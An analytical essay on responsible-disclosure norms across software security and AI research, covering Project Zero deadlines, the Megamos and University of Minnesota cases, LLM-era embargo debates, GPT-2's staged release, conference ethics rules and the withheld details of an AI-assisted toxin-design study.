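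In Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier expressed mixed feelings about the change. The notice is a small attention hazard in Bostrom's sense. Project Zero argues that it gives attackers nothing useful, since everyone knows that complex software has flaws. That argument is reasonable for a product as large as an operating system, but less so for a small component that an attacker could search quickly. The trial was still running in November 2026, when Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed flaws reported to Apple a few days earlier.

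### Whether deadlines speed up fixes

Vendors nearly always meet Project Zero's deadline. By July 2025, Project Zero had reported 2,131 flaws with a 90-day deadline and had published only 95 of them without a fix. It introduced a 14-day extension in February 2015. Of the 1,927 flaws counted since then, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 during the extension, leaving 60. About 80% of the flaws that missed the main deadline were therefore fixed in the following two weeks. This is partly because Project Zero grants the extra days only to vendors who promise a fix within them, but vendors do seem to time their fixes to the deadline.

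Project Zero reports that one vendor responded 40% faster over a seven-year period and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates. It chose those examples itself, and the vendors might have improved as much without a deadline. It also acknowledges that some vendors have prioritized its reports over those without a deadline, so part of the improvement may have come from delaying other fixes.

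In an independent study of CERT/CC's records and a second database, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), the economist Ashish Arora and colleagues found that once a flaw was public, a vendor's chance of releasing a fix at any given moment rose nearly two and a half times. The study measured the effect of publication rather than of an approaching deadline. But a deadline can only work if vendors dislike having unfixed flaws made public, and the study suggests that they do.

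A drawback of deadlines is that some users learn of a flaw at the same time as attackers and have no fix to install. Project Zero thinks this makes little difference, because its reports typically describe one of several flaws that an attacker would have to combine, and anyone skilled enough to find the rest could probably manage without the report. This argument applies better to elaborate attacks on phones and browsers than to a simple flaw in a web server that an attacker can exploit without combining it with others. The Rapid7 report found that attackers quickly exploited newly disclosed flaws, which is a reason to doubt that publication is generally so harmless.

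### Why vendors and researchers comply

A vendor cannot prevent publication by ignoring a report, arguing about it or promising to look into it later. It can only make sure that a fix is ready first. The threat to publish is believable because researchers want to publish anyway. Publication broke Szilard's pact in 1939, but coordinated disclosure allows a researcher to publish on the announced date if the vendor fails to cooperate.

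Researchers have their own reasons to wait, since the advisory credits them by name and conferences expect them to have acted ethically. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), a leading security conference, told authors in its 2022 call for papers, *43rd IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy*, that notifying vendors 45 to 90 days before publication was consistent with their ethical obligations, and it reserved longer delays for exceptional situations. A researcher who waits a year to please a vendor could therefore also have to explain the decision.

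Many vendors also offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or punish researchers who test a system in good faith and follow stated rules. Those rules usually include giving the vendor time to fix the flaw. This incentive depends partly on law, since the promise is only worth having because the vendor might otherwise sue. It also binds only the vendor that makes it. Some vendors also want researchers to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and CERT/CC advises researchers to consider the legal implications before they report a flaw.

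### The Megamos injunction

In 2013 a court stopped three researchers who had given more notice than either deadline required. Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham, with Roel Verdult and Baris Ege of Radboud University in the Netherlands, had found weaknesses in Megamos Crypto, a chip-based system that many cars used to check for the right key. They told the chip's maker about the weaknesses roughly nine months before they were due to present their paper at USENIX Security, another leading conference.

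Volkswagen, which used the chip in its cars, asked the researchers to leave out the secret algorithm central to the system. They refused, and the company went to the High Court in London. In June 2013 the judge issued an interim injunction, a temporary order until a full trial. He relied on the law of confidential information. The researchers had worked out the algorithm from a program sold online, and he thought the program's makers had probably obtained the secret improperly. He accepted that academic free speech was important but gave more weight to the security of millions of cars.

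The paper appeared in 2015, after the parties had settled, with one sentence removed. Volkswagen had delayed publication by two years, although the program the researchers extracted the algorithm from had been available since 2009. The researchers had followed the profession's custom, but this didn't protect them because their arrangements were with the chip's maker, and Volkswagen could still sue on its own account. A 90-day deadline also suits cars poorly, because owners can't fix the chip by downloading an update.

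### The Minnesota patches

The University of Minnesota case of 2021 shows that penalties can be severe even when no court is involved. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu wanted to find out whether someone could slip security flaws into Linux, the open-source operating system, by hiding them in small corrections. In August 2020 they used false names to send five patches (proposed code changes) to developers of the kernel, the core of Linux. Three contained real bugs, and the developers rejected all three, though not always because of the bugs. The fourth was meant to contain a bug but turned out to be valid. The fifth was an ordinary correction that the researchers sent from the wrong account.

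IEEE S&P accepted their paper with reviews that put it in the top 5% of submissions. One reviewer briefly raised an ethical concern, but nobody followed up. According to a later statement by IEEE S&P (2021), the authors posted the paper's abstract on Twitter in November 2020, and people objected that they had experimented on the kernel's developers without consent. A group of security professionals and academics made the same complaint to the conference in *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*.

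The conference's chairs told the authors to consult their university's ethics board. The board decided that the study was not human-subjects research and so was outside its jurisdiction. Lu's website called this an exemption. The conference kept the paper because of the board's decision. It later admitted that the authors should have consulted the board before the experiment, and found that they had given the board too little detail about it.

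The ban followed a separate set of patches that another Minnesota researcher, Aditya Pakki, sent the developers on 6 April 2021. The patches were poor quality, and Pakki said they were based on the output of a new bug-finding tool. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the kernel, thought they were a continuation of the same experiment. According to *Intentionally buggy commits for fame* (Edge, 2021), he wrote, "Our community does not appreciate being experimented on." He told other maintainers to reject contributions from Minnesota addresses by default. He also prepared to remove 190 earlier contributions from the university and listed 68 more for manual review.

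The university suspended the research the next day. The Linux Foundation, which supports the kernel's development, asked the researchers to disclose all the buggy patches and withdraw the paper, according to Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. On 24 April, Lu (2021) apologised in *An open letter to the Linux community* for not obtaining permission. The researchers had not asked for it because they feared that developers who knew about the study would look out for the patches.

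The authors withdrew the paper before the conference could vote on retracting it. The conference's programme committee had concluded that the study violated the field's ethical guidelines, and that the researchers could have learned at least as much from a simulated project, with far less potential for harm. It had also found that the experiments did not convincingly support the paper's main claims. The conference issued its statement on 6 May, about two weeks after Kroah-Hartman's accusation.

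### Whether the penalty was fair

Linux developers re-examined 435 contributions associated with the University of Minnesota. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* reports that 349 were correct, 39 still needed fixing and later changes had already fixed another 25. Most of the rest no longer mattered or predated the research group. According to a reader's comment under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), the Linux Foundation's technical advisory board thanked 85 developers for this work.

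The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) maintained that only the August 2020 patches belonged to the experiment, and described the April 2021 patches as superfluous and poor but sent in good faith. Kroah-Hartman had therefore been right that the group had deceived the kernel's developers, but apparently wrong about the April patches that made him act. On 29 April he was still describing contributions from the university as made in "bad faith". Kees Cook, a member of the advisory board, conceded in *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (2021) that this wording should have distinguished deliberate flaws from accidental ones.

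A university that followed the AAUP's standards could not have imposed this penalty, which came before the investigation and applied to everybody with a Minnesota address, including people who had nothing to do with the study. But the maintainers were not the researchers' employer. They owed nobody a place in the project, and they had good reason to distrust code from a group that had deceived them. The advisory board gave the university a way to contribute again by asking it to find an experienced developer and review its patches internally before sending them.

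Some LWN readers thought the outrage was excessive and compared the study to the fake phishing emails that companies send their staff. Others replied that employees have usually agreed to such tests. One academic who had complained to the conference argued that wasting people's time without their consent is itself a harm.

All these penalties were for how the researchers had conducted the study. Nobody in authority treated the result as an information hazard. The conference's reviewers had noted that the basic threat was already known, and the Linux Foundation wanted the researchers to reveal more about their patches. The case therefore resembles the Zurich experiment on Reddit. It is evidence that a community can quickly punish researchers for mistreating it, but it provides little evidence about whether the same community would punish an honest researcher for publishing something dangerous.

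### New ethics rules at conferences

IEEE S&P responded by creating a research ethics committee for 2022. The conference initially said that the committee could reject papers regardless of their technical merit, but the call for papers only let the committee suggest rejection to the conference's chairs. USENIX Security set up its own committee the same year. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues interviewed 20 security researchers for *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026). Nine of them mentioned the Minnesota paper as a reason for the growing attention to ethics. One senior researcher called it merely a catalyst. The committees still have only an advisory role.

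These rules cover the dangers of publishing as well as the treatment of participants. The IEEE S&P call requires authors who find a vulnerability to explain in detail how they have dealt with it or plan to. In 2025 USENIX Security went further and required an ethics section in every paper. The first round rejected over 20% of papers, mainly because authors had left the section out. That is a real penalty, but mostly for missing paperwork. Some of the researchers Hantke and colleagues interviewed also worried that authors would have AI models write the section.

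### When several people find the same flaw

An embargo protects users only while attackers don't know about the flaw. By 2026, AI tools were finding so many flaws that some maintainers doubted they could still assume attackers didn't know about an embargoed one. They argued about this on oss-security, a public mailing list for open-source security, in a thread called *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026).

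Jeremy Stanley, who helps handle security reports for the cloud software OpenStack, started the thread on 28 April. He described an unending deluge of reports from researchers using large language models. He was tempted to assume that anyone could easily find these flaws, and to stop handling the reports under embargo. He also worried that AI companies might train their models on what users typed, so that a researcher's private work could help another user find the same flaw.

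Jacob Bachmeyer replied that maintainers should treat these flaws as already public. Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at the software company Red Hat, offered some evidence when he said that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaw to his team before the embargo ended. In May, Alan Coopersmith of Oracle added that the maintainers of the Linux kernel and of three widely used internet name servers seemed to agree with Stanley.

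The longer an embargo lasts, the more likely it is that somebody else will find the flaw before it ends. If the chance of this is 1% each day, the chance over T days is 1 - 0.99^T, which is about 13% over 14 days, 36% over 45 days and 60% over 90 days. The 1% is only an illustration, and the second finder may be another honest researcher. But as the rate of rediscovery rises, the case for long embargoes weakens well before the case for short ones disappears.

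Greg Dahlman made the best argument against Stanley's proposal. He wrote that it matters whether someone found the flaw with a small model on a home computer or by spending tens of thousands of dollars on computing. Other people will soon repeat the cheap search but may not repeat the expensive one. He added that dropping embargoes would not speed up fixes, and that constant public emergencies would probably slow maintainers down. On his first point, maintainers could reasonably ask reporters which tool they used and roughly what the search cost, and set the embargo accordingly.

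A reporter posting as ROI AI doubted that duplicates were common. ROI AI had sent about a dozen reports to OpenStack, and nobody had called any of them invalid or a duplicate. A dozen reports to one project are too few to settle the question, especially given Lang's evidence to the contrary. ROI AI also argued that when duplicates do occur, they help maintainers see which flaws to fix first. Bachmeyer referred ROI AI back to Lang's evidence. According to another message in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, secrecy takes work, which is wasted if an attacker using the same tool finds the flaw in the meantime.

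ROI AI had a stronger complaint about one report. OpenStack had made public a serious flaw that ROI AI had reported, and ROI AI wrote that it would not have reported the flaw if it had known this would happen. Coordinated disclosure depends on researchers choosing to report, so maintainers who publish too readily may stop receiving private reports and learn about flaws from attackers instead.

Embargoes were still in use by the autumn. Linux distributors, which package the system for users, share advance warnings on a private mailing list that normally limits secrecy to 14 days. Openwall, which runs the list, counted 139 reports between January and October 2026, all of which were embargoed, for an average of 8.6 days. The monthly averages rose and fell without a clear trend. These figures exclude flaws that maintainers announced publicly without using the private list, so they don't measure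 how many projects had done what Stanley was tempted to do.

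## GPT-2 and publication rules in machine learning

In February 2019 the AI laboratory OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to release the full version because people might misuse it. OpenAI called the decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from software security. The comparison was awkward because OpenAI was worried about how well GPT-2 worked, not about a flaw that someone could fix.

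### Four releases in nine months

GPT-2 learned to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages, and it could continue an opening sentence for several paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses the laboratory feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI withheld the full trained model, the training data and the training code, but published a technical paper, code for generating text, and a smaller version of the model with less than a tenth as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

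In February OpenAI promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. In May it announced a staged release, in which it would publish progressively larger versions and study the effects of each.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the new model | What else OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four sizes, for research on detection and bias |
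| August | 774 million | Report on the release, standard contract for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A system for detecting GPT-2's text |

OpenAI originally gave the sizes of the three smaller GPT-2 models as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. Synced (2019), a technology news site, covered the last release the same day.

OpenAI also gave outside researchers early access to the larger versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) names four partner institutions. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the model's text, the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model, the University of Oregon studied its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how to detect its output. Each partner signed an agreement that ruled out commercial use, used the model through a controlled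 interface, or did both.

In November OpenAI reported that people in Cornell's survey had rated the credibility of the largest model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million version. OpenAI treated the small gain over the 774-million version as a reason to release the largest model. By the same measure, withholding it after August seems to have protected people from very little.

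### Researchers who copied the model

By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had publicly released a full-size model. Szilard got less cooperation from his rivals in 1939. Some of the groups may have kept their models private for commercial reasons, though, rather than out of concern about misuse.

Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, intended to publish his copy of GPT-2 but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Two master's students at Brown University did publish theirs, partly to show how easy it was. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, objected to OpenAI's delay in an interview for *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, saying that software researchers often delay publication by only about a month, while OpenAI had waited several months. OpenAI had no way to penalise the students, who needed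 neither its permission nor its model.

Leahy and the Brown students had the same kind of finding, but Leahy withheld his and the students published theirs, so his restraint could not keep it from the public. The case resembles the unilateralist's curse, although the students had not simply underestimated the danger. They thought withholding was futile and published to prove it.

Other developers had released even larger models by November, which made the delay less useful as a safeguard. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, saying it wanted to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

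### Little sign of misuse

OpenAI watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues sorted potential misusers by skill, from curious amateurs to programmers who could build a spam tool to state-backed groups. They found some people discussing misuse, but those people showed little technical understanding and did not seem to have written any code. In November OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

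The discussions had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues blamed them on the media attention that followed the first announcement, so OpenAI's public warning was apparently an attention hazard itself.

The monitoring could not reveal much about state-backed groups, which don't plan their operations on public forums. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. Middlebury researchers showed that misuse was possible by training GPT-2 further to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI may have observed no misuse because it had exaggerated the danger or because the delay had worked. Exaggeration seems more likely, at least for amateurs and spammers, because they had the 774-million-parameter version for over two months and apparently didn't misuse it.

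### The charge of publicity-seeking

Many researchers were suspicious of OpenAI's motives. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), written a day after the announcement, reported that academics who worked on language had reacted mostly negatively, and that some claimed OpenAI had no reason to withhold the model except to attract media coverage. According to *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019), Zachary Lipton, a prominent critic, suggested that withholding it was either futile or a disingenuous way to create hype.

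Milder critics objected to the presentation. The digital-rights group EFF thought that, whether or not OpenAI's decision was right, its release strategy could have been much better, and complained that OpenAI had hinted at danger without enough support. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His institute had helped develop a similar model, Grover, and had also released it gradually. By contrast, The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that AI research could not progress sustainably unless developers considered how people might misuse their models.

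Outsiders can't settle what OpenAI's motives were, because calling a model dangerous attracts attention whether or not the laboratory wants it. But a publicity stunt would not have required nine months of monitoring and outside research. OpenAI also admitted from the start that other researchers could reproduce the work and that it wasn't sure the decision was right. Its policy director, Jack Clark, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. This is a reasonable defence, but it implies that GPT-2 may not have been dangerous enough to justify the precaution by itself.

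The precedent had less influence than Clark hoped. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recounts that companies mostly tested their models, added safeguards and then released them, until Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public in 2026. In 2022, Stability AI attempted a gradual release of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, by offering it on a hosted service before releasing the trained model. Somebody leaked the model after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

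A staged release also lets the developer choose who sees the model early, and OpenAI chose its own partners for GPT-2. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed giving that choice to a neutral board, so that outside researchers need not fear losing access if they report something unflattering.

### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Both sides of the GPT-2 dispute borrowed arguments from software security, sometimes loosely. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI by arguing that such models weren't dangerous. When his own team published one in full, he said that such models were dangerous and that this was a reason for openness.

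In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe propose testing such claims by asking whether publishing a result would help people who want to do harm more than it would help those trying to stop them. They consider only deliberate misuse and leave the other benefits of open science to a separate judgement.

Publishing a result does little to help attackers who would have discovered it themselves or learned it from each other. It also does little for those who don't read research, can't understand it, or would still need expensive equipment. The attackers who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to use a result but not to discover it.

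Which attackers benefit depends on what the researcher releases. A new insight mainly helps skilled attackers who had missed it, code helps less skilled ones, and a trained model helps those who can't afford to train their own. OpenAI published the insight behind GPT-2 but withheld the trained model, which hindered poorly funded spammers more than governments.

Defenders gain from publication if they didn't already know about the danger and can respond to it. Their ability to respond depends on whether a defence exists, how many people will work on one after reading the paper, and how quickly it can reach everyone who needs it. Most software flaws meet these conditions, because programmers can often write a complete fix within weeks and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw on their own, so secrecy gives less protection than it seems to. Shevlane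 and Dafoe therefore think there is a reasonable case for publishing software flaws once the maker has had time to prepare a fix.

Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. The only complete remedy was for owners to stop using master keys, building by building. Defending against published nuclear research is harder still. Publishing uranium enrichment methods, such as centrifuge designs, in the 1960s would have helped more countries build bombs without helping anyone build better shelters.

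Shevlane and Dafoe exclude the argument that another group will soon publish the same thing. They say researchers should instead ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". That is the right question for a profession choosing a common rule, because otherwise every researcher could justify publishing by saying that others will. It is less useful to a single laboratory whose rivals have already said they will publish. If that laboratory withheld its findings, it would lose credit, and the public would gain a delay of perhaps a few weeks.

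### Why software customs may not suit AI

Shevlane and Dafoe expect AI misuse to be harder to defend against because it often exploits social habits instead of faulty code. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The fraud worked because people recognise each other by voice, a useful habit that nobody can patch. Researchers sometimes propose warning the public about fake text or speech, but people who heed the warning may also stop believing what is true.

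Automated detection offers only partial protection. Grover's developers filtered its fake news through their own detector and found that the articles that got through were harder to detect, unless they retrained the detector on many such articles. An attacker with a copy of the detector could filter articles the same way. A detector for fake voices might also have to monitor everyone's calls.

OpenAI could detect about 95% of the largest GPT-2 model's text, and considered this too low to rely on a detector alone. In August it had estimated that a practical system would need an accuracy of at least 99.9%. The difference matters because people write most text. If a detector wrongly flagged 5% of human posts, it would flag 50,000 out of every million, compared with 1,000 at an error rate of 0.1%.

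Attackers and defenders also differ in what they could discover on their own. Companies such as Facebook, which would have to defend their platforms, employ many AI researchers and might find an important result themselves. Most attackers could not, though some could follow a published method. In such cases, attackers would learn more from publication than defenders would.

The Partnership on AI, a group of technology companies, academics and civil-society organisations, notes that coordinated disclosure is difficult to copy in machine learning. A researcher who finds a bug in Microsoft's software can tell Microsoft, but it is unclear whom to tell about a method for making realistic fake video, because the weakness is in human eyesight. The researcher could notify people who work on detection, but would have to verify that they do this work, and might reveal the method's existence while looking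 for them.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does. They don't estimate the fraction, and the GPT-2 case gives their conclusion little support because the feared misuse did not appear. Their framework also implies that the same publication rule should not apply to all AI findings. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every user at once, so a jailbreak of that model is closer to a software flaw than GPT-2 was, if the company can find a working fix.

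### Openness, prudence and underground research

Whittlestone and Ovadya attribute most disagreements about openness to different beliefs about how large the risks are on each side, whether holding back would prevent misuse, and whether much more dangerous systems are coming soon. Chip Huyen's view of GPT-2 shows why it helps to separate these beliefs. Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought staged release did little good in that case because the work was so easy to copy, but that it might set a useful precedent.

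Whittlestone and Ovadya also point out that few AI researchers publish everything. They often leave out data, code or trained models for practical or commercial reasons, and nobody calls this a breach of openness. The field therefore has no tradition of total openness to abandon by restricting some releases. But restrictions could concentrate power in a few rich laboratories, and a laboratory could use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep its advances to itself. Whittlestone and Ovadya want established procedures for these decisions, partly to give outsiders some reason to trust the decisions.

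Hagendorff wanted machine learning researchers to recognise "forbidden knowledge", results too dangerous to produce or share, as those in nuclear physics and synthetic biology already did. He proposed criteria for reviewing work that people could easily misuse, such as systems that generate text or video, infer personality, manipulate behaviour or find software flaws. Text generators have since become ordinary consumer products. Criteria that reviewers apply to each result are probably more durable than a list of forbidden subjects, which would have needed frequent revision.

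The Montreal AI Ethics Institute considered whether strict norms could create a "black market" for research, where papers too risky for journals might circulate with less criticism. It largely dismissed the danger because most AI researchers work for universities or companies and need respectable publications to advance. The institute underestimated how easily researchers can bypass journals, as OpenAI did when it announced GPT-2 on its own website. Strict journal rules would more likely lead researchers to publish risky papers openly, as preprints or company posts, than to circulate them in secret.

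The institute also proposed that reviewers score each paper's risks. For every risk on a list, a reviewer would multiply a weight for its severity by a likelihood from 0 to 5, then add up the results. A paper whose average total exceeded a threshold could face rejection, outside review or stricter conditions. Adding the risks together can mislead, because four minor risks, each with a weight of 1 and a likelihood of 3, total 12 and so outscore an unlikely catastrophe with a weight of 10 and a likelihood of 1, which scores 10.

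To prevent bias, the institute wanted publishers to keep a public list of rejected papers with the reasons for each rejection. For papers rejected as hazardous, that list would help people work out which dangerous findings to look for.

### What researchers said about review

A survey conducted during GPT-2's staged release suggests that machine-learning researchers were more willing to accept limits than the public reaction implied. The survey, reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021), went to 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or the International Conference on Machine Learning, two leading conferences. Between 16 September and 13 October 2019, 524 people (17%) completed at least part of it.

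Fifty-nine per cent of respondents agreed that research institutions should practise prepublication review, 20% strongly and 39% somewhat. This was defined in the question as a strong norm or policy of serious discussion about the ethics of publishing. Respondents who were more familiar with AI safety, or gave it higher priority, were more likely to agree. The question did not cover whether reviewers should be able to stop a paper, and support for that might well have been lower.

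Of the same researchers, 84% said that authors must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% said this about the trained model. OpenAI had described its methods and withheld its model, so its decision was compatible with what most respondents thought authors must share.

The low response rate leaves room for error. Respondents were more likely to work in universities than the people who didn't reply, and they scored lower on a standard citation measure. The survey is also seven years old and predates the products that made language models familiar to the public.

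### Recommendations and conference rules

The Partnership on AI used discussions across the field to write a white paper with six recommendations for individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. It had also described several ways to time a release. A researcher can wait until safeguards exist, announce a fixed release date, or wait for some event, such as another group preparing to publish similar work. The last option limits the credit a researcher loses by waiting, but the researcher has to know what rivals are about to do.

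The Partnership acknowledged the risks of each organisation acting alone. A competitor might launch a system while a careful laboratory was still working on safeguards. A conference might reject a paper because its authors had responsibly withheld their data. Young researchers might choose employers that let them publish everything. A voluntary white paper can't solve these coordination problems because ignoring it carries no penalty.

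Conferences can penalise authors by rejecting their papers. In 2020 NeurIPS required every submission to include a section on the work's positive and negative broader impacts. Reviewers could also flag a paper for ethical concerns. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports that papers flagged this way went to ethics advisers if they had strong technical reviews. The advisers assessed 13 papers. The conference rejected four of these and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact section or removed problematic data.

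The four rejections show that a leading machine-learning conference was willing to turn down technically strong work on ethical grounds. But the conference released little information about the rejected papers, and removing a dataset usually addresses problems of privacy or consent, so this isn't evidence that it was willing to suppress dangerous findings.

Authors also had reason to be confused about whether an impact statement could get their paper rejected. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) notes that the conference's FAQ said it would not reject a paper solely because of its impact statement. The call for papers said that it might reject a paper "for ethical considerations". These rules were compatible because the ethics review was separate from the statement, but an author could easily have thought they conflicted. Some authors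 treated the statement as a formality, and one paper declared that the work had no foreseeable societal consequence.

NeurIPS later replaced the compulsory section with a checklist that still covered negative impacts but gave authors more flexibility, according to *AI Ethics Statements* (2021). *Atomist or Holist?* (2022) reports that CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, adapted the NeurIPS guidelines in 2022 but only "strongly encourages" authors to discuss the consequences of their work. The International Conference on Learning Representations introduced a code of ethics for its 2021 meeting.

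An author can satisfy a request to discuss societal consequences without changing anything about the publication. Security conferences have asked for something much more specific. IEEE S&P, for example, requires authors to explain how they handled any vulnerability they found, and they can comply by notifying the vendor and waiting before they publish. However, Lent and colleagues found no mention of notifying vendors in the AI papers they read.

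### What happens when nobody checks

Publishers' rules on AI-assisted writing show how little authors might do to comply with a rule that isn't enforced. The rules are recent, widespread and easy to count, and they rely on authors to volunteer information that might be held against them, though they don't concern hazardous findings.

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, examined 5,114 journals and found that about 70% had a policy on AI use. Nearly all of those policies allowed AI but required authors to disclose it. Of 75,172 papers published since 2023 whose full text they could search, only 76 (about 0.1%) disclosed using AI to help with the writing. They estimated that in early 2025 about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it.

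AI use grew at about the same rate in journals with and without policies. That alone would not be a failure, since most of the policies were never meant to reduce it. The disclosures are more telling. Two-thirds of them appeared in journals with policies, which is roughly what one would expect if the policies had no effect, given that about 70% of journals had one. (The comparison is rough because journals publish different numbers of papers.)

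The figures probably overstate noncompliance somewhat. He and Bu looked for disclosures in the methods and acknowledgements, so they would have missed any made only in a cover letter. Their detection method can mistake formulaic human writing for AI text, and it cannot distinguish a sentence polished by AI from a paragraph invented by it. Some policies were also too new to have affected the papers. Disclosure had risen by the first quarter of 2025, but only to 0.43%.

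Unclear rules are partly to blame. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) notes that the ACM requires authors to disclose AI use fully, but that publishers' policies generally give little guidance on how much detail to include. Authors also have a selfish reason not to disclose AI use. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which readers rated a manuscript 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale when they knew AI had helped. The same research found that only 1.5% of medical manuscripts disclosed such help.

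Castellacci and colleagues argue that voluntary norms work when violations are visible and people who comply benefit directly. Authors who are honest about using AI risk their reputations, while the benefits go to science as a whole. They compare this with advance registration of clinical trials, which researchers at first resisted as an admission that they couldn't be trusted. Registration became a mark of quality over about a decade, largely because leading journals required and displayed it.

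Rules on hazardous findings are easier to enforce in one respect, because a reviewer can see whether a paper prints a working attack, though not whether the authors warned the system's maker first. USENIX Security's mass rejections in 2025 show that a conference can make authors include an ethics section. To check a claim in that section that they warned the maker, someone would have to ask the maker for the date of the report.

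## Withholding part of the results on AI-designed toxins

Two groups of researchers have published warnings that AI could help someone design toxins, but withheld the details that would be most useful for doing so. The first group left those details out of its 2022 paper. The second group, in 2025, set up a permanent scheme for sharing the details it withheld with vetted researchers, which nobody had been able to do for the bird flu papers.

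### A drug company's thought experiment

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, in Raleigh, North Carolina, uses AI to search for new drugs. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited the company to tell a 2021 conference how someone might misuse such software. "The thought had never previously struck us," the company's researchers wrote afterwards, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022).

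Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, set the software to look for toxic molecules and left it running overnight on a 2015 Mac. It proposed 40,000 in under six hours. Some were known chemical weapons, and the software predicted that some of the new ones would be even more toxic, but nobody made any of the molecules.

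Urbina and Ekins published the result in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022. Their co-authors were Filippa Lentzos, who studies international security at King's College London, and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory. The paper described the general idea, the number of molecules and how little effort the search had taken. The authors withheld the details of their approach from readers but let the journal's reviewers see them. One reviewer, Carina Prunkl, had studied the impact statements that NeurIPS required. The conference's organisers and participants had also asked questions and given feedback. Several outsiders with relevant knowledge could therefore have objected, although no committee had to approve the paper.

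The researchers published mainly because the work had been so easy. Urbina told The Verge, in an interview excerpted in Lifeboat Foundation's *AI suggested 40,000 new possible chemical weapons in just six hours*, that someone who could program and knew some machine learning could probably build something similar in "a good weekend of work". Much of what the company had used was free.

This is a good reason to warn people, but it also means withholding the details gave little protection. Somebody who could repeat the work in a weekend mostly needed the idea, which the paper supplied. Bostrom's term for this is an idea hazard, while the withheld details were a data hazard. Urbina and his colleagues had spent their careers on such software without thinking of misusing it, so some potential attackers presumably hadn't thought of it either.

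The researchers judged that other drug companies needed the idea more than attackers did, but the companies couldn't do much with it straight away. No software maker could issue a fix, and the researchers complained that there were few if any checks on companies that synthesise chemicals to order. They recommended that developers offer their models through a controlled interface and share code and data only on request. They also wanted a hotline for reporting suspicious work, discussion at scientific conferences and better ethical training for students. These proposals are sensible, but most would take years.

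### How critics judged the danger

The chemistry drew more criticism than the decision to publish. A month after the paper appeared, von Csefalvay (2022) called AI-designed chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" in *A different shade of grey* and remarked that the world already had enough chemical warfare agents. An attacker would probably prefer a known agent to an untested one, so a longer list of candidates may not add much danger.

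Sciencebase's *Whoops! AI might have invented 40000 new toxic nerve agents…but probably not* was also sceptical, but credited Urbina and his colleagues with taking care not to disclose the details. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of drug design, notes that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect the software towards harm, but not that the molecules were toxic, because nobody had tested them.

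The figure of 40,000 is therefore a count of predictions, and press coverage gave it more weight than it deserved. If the sceptics are right, publication did little harm, but the warning was also less urgent than it sounded. Withholding the details made this harder to settle, because a chemist who doubted the predictions could repeat the general exercise but couldn't check the molecules the company had found.

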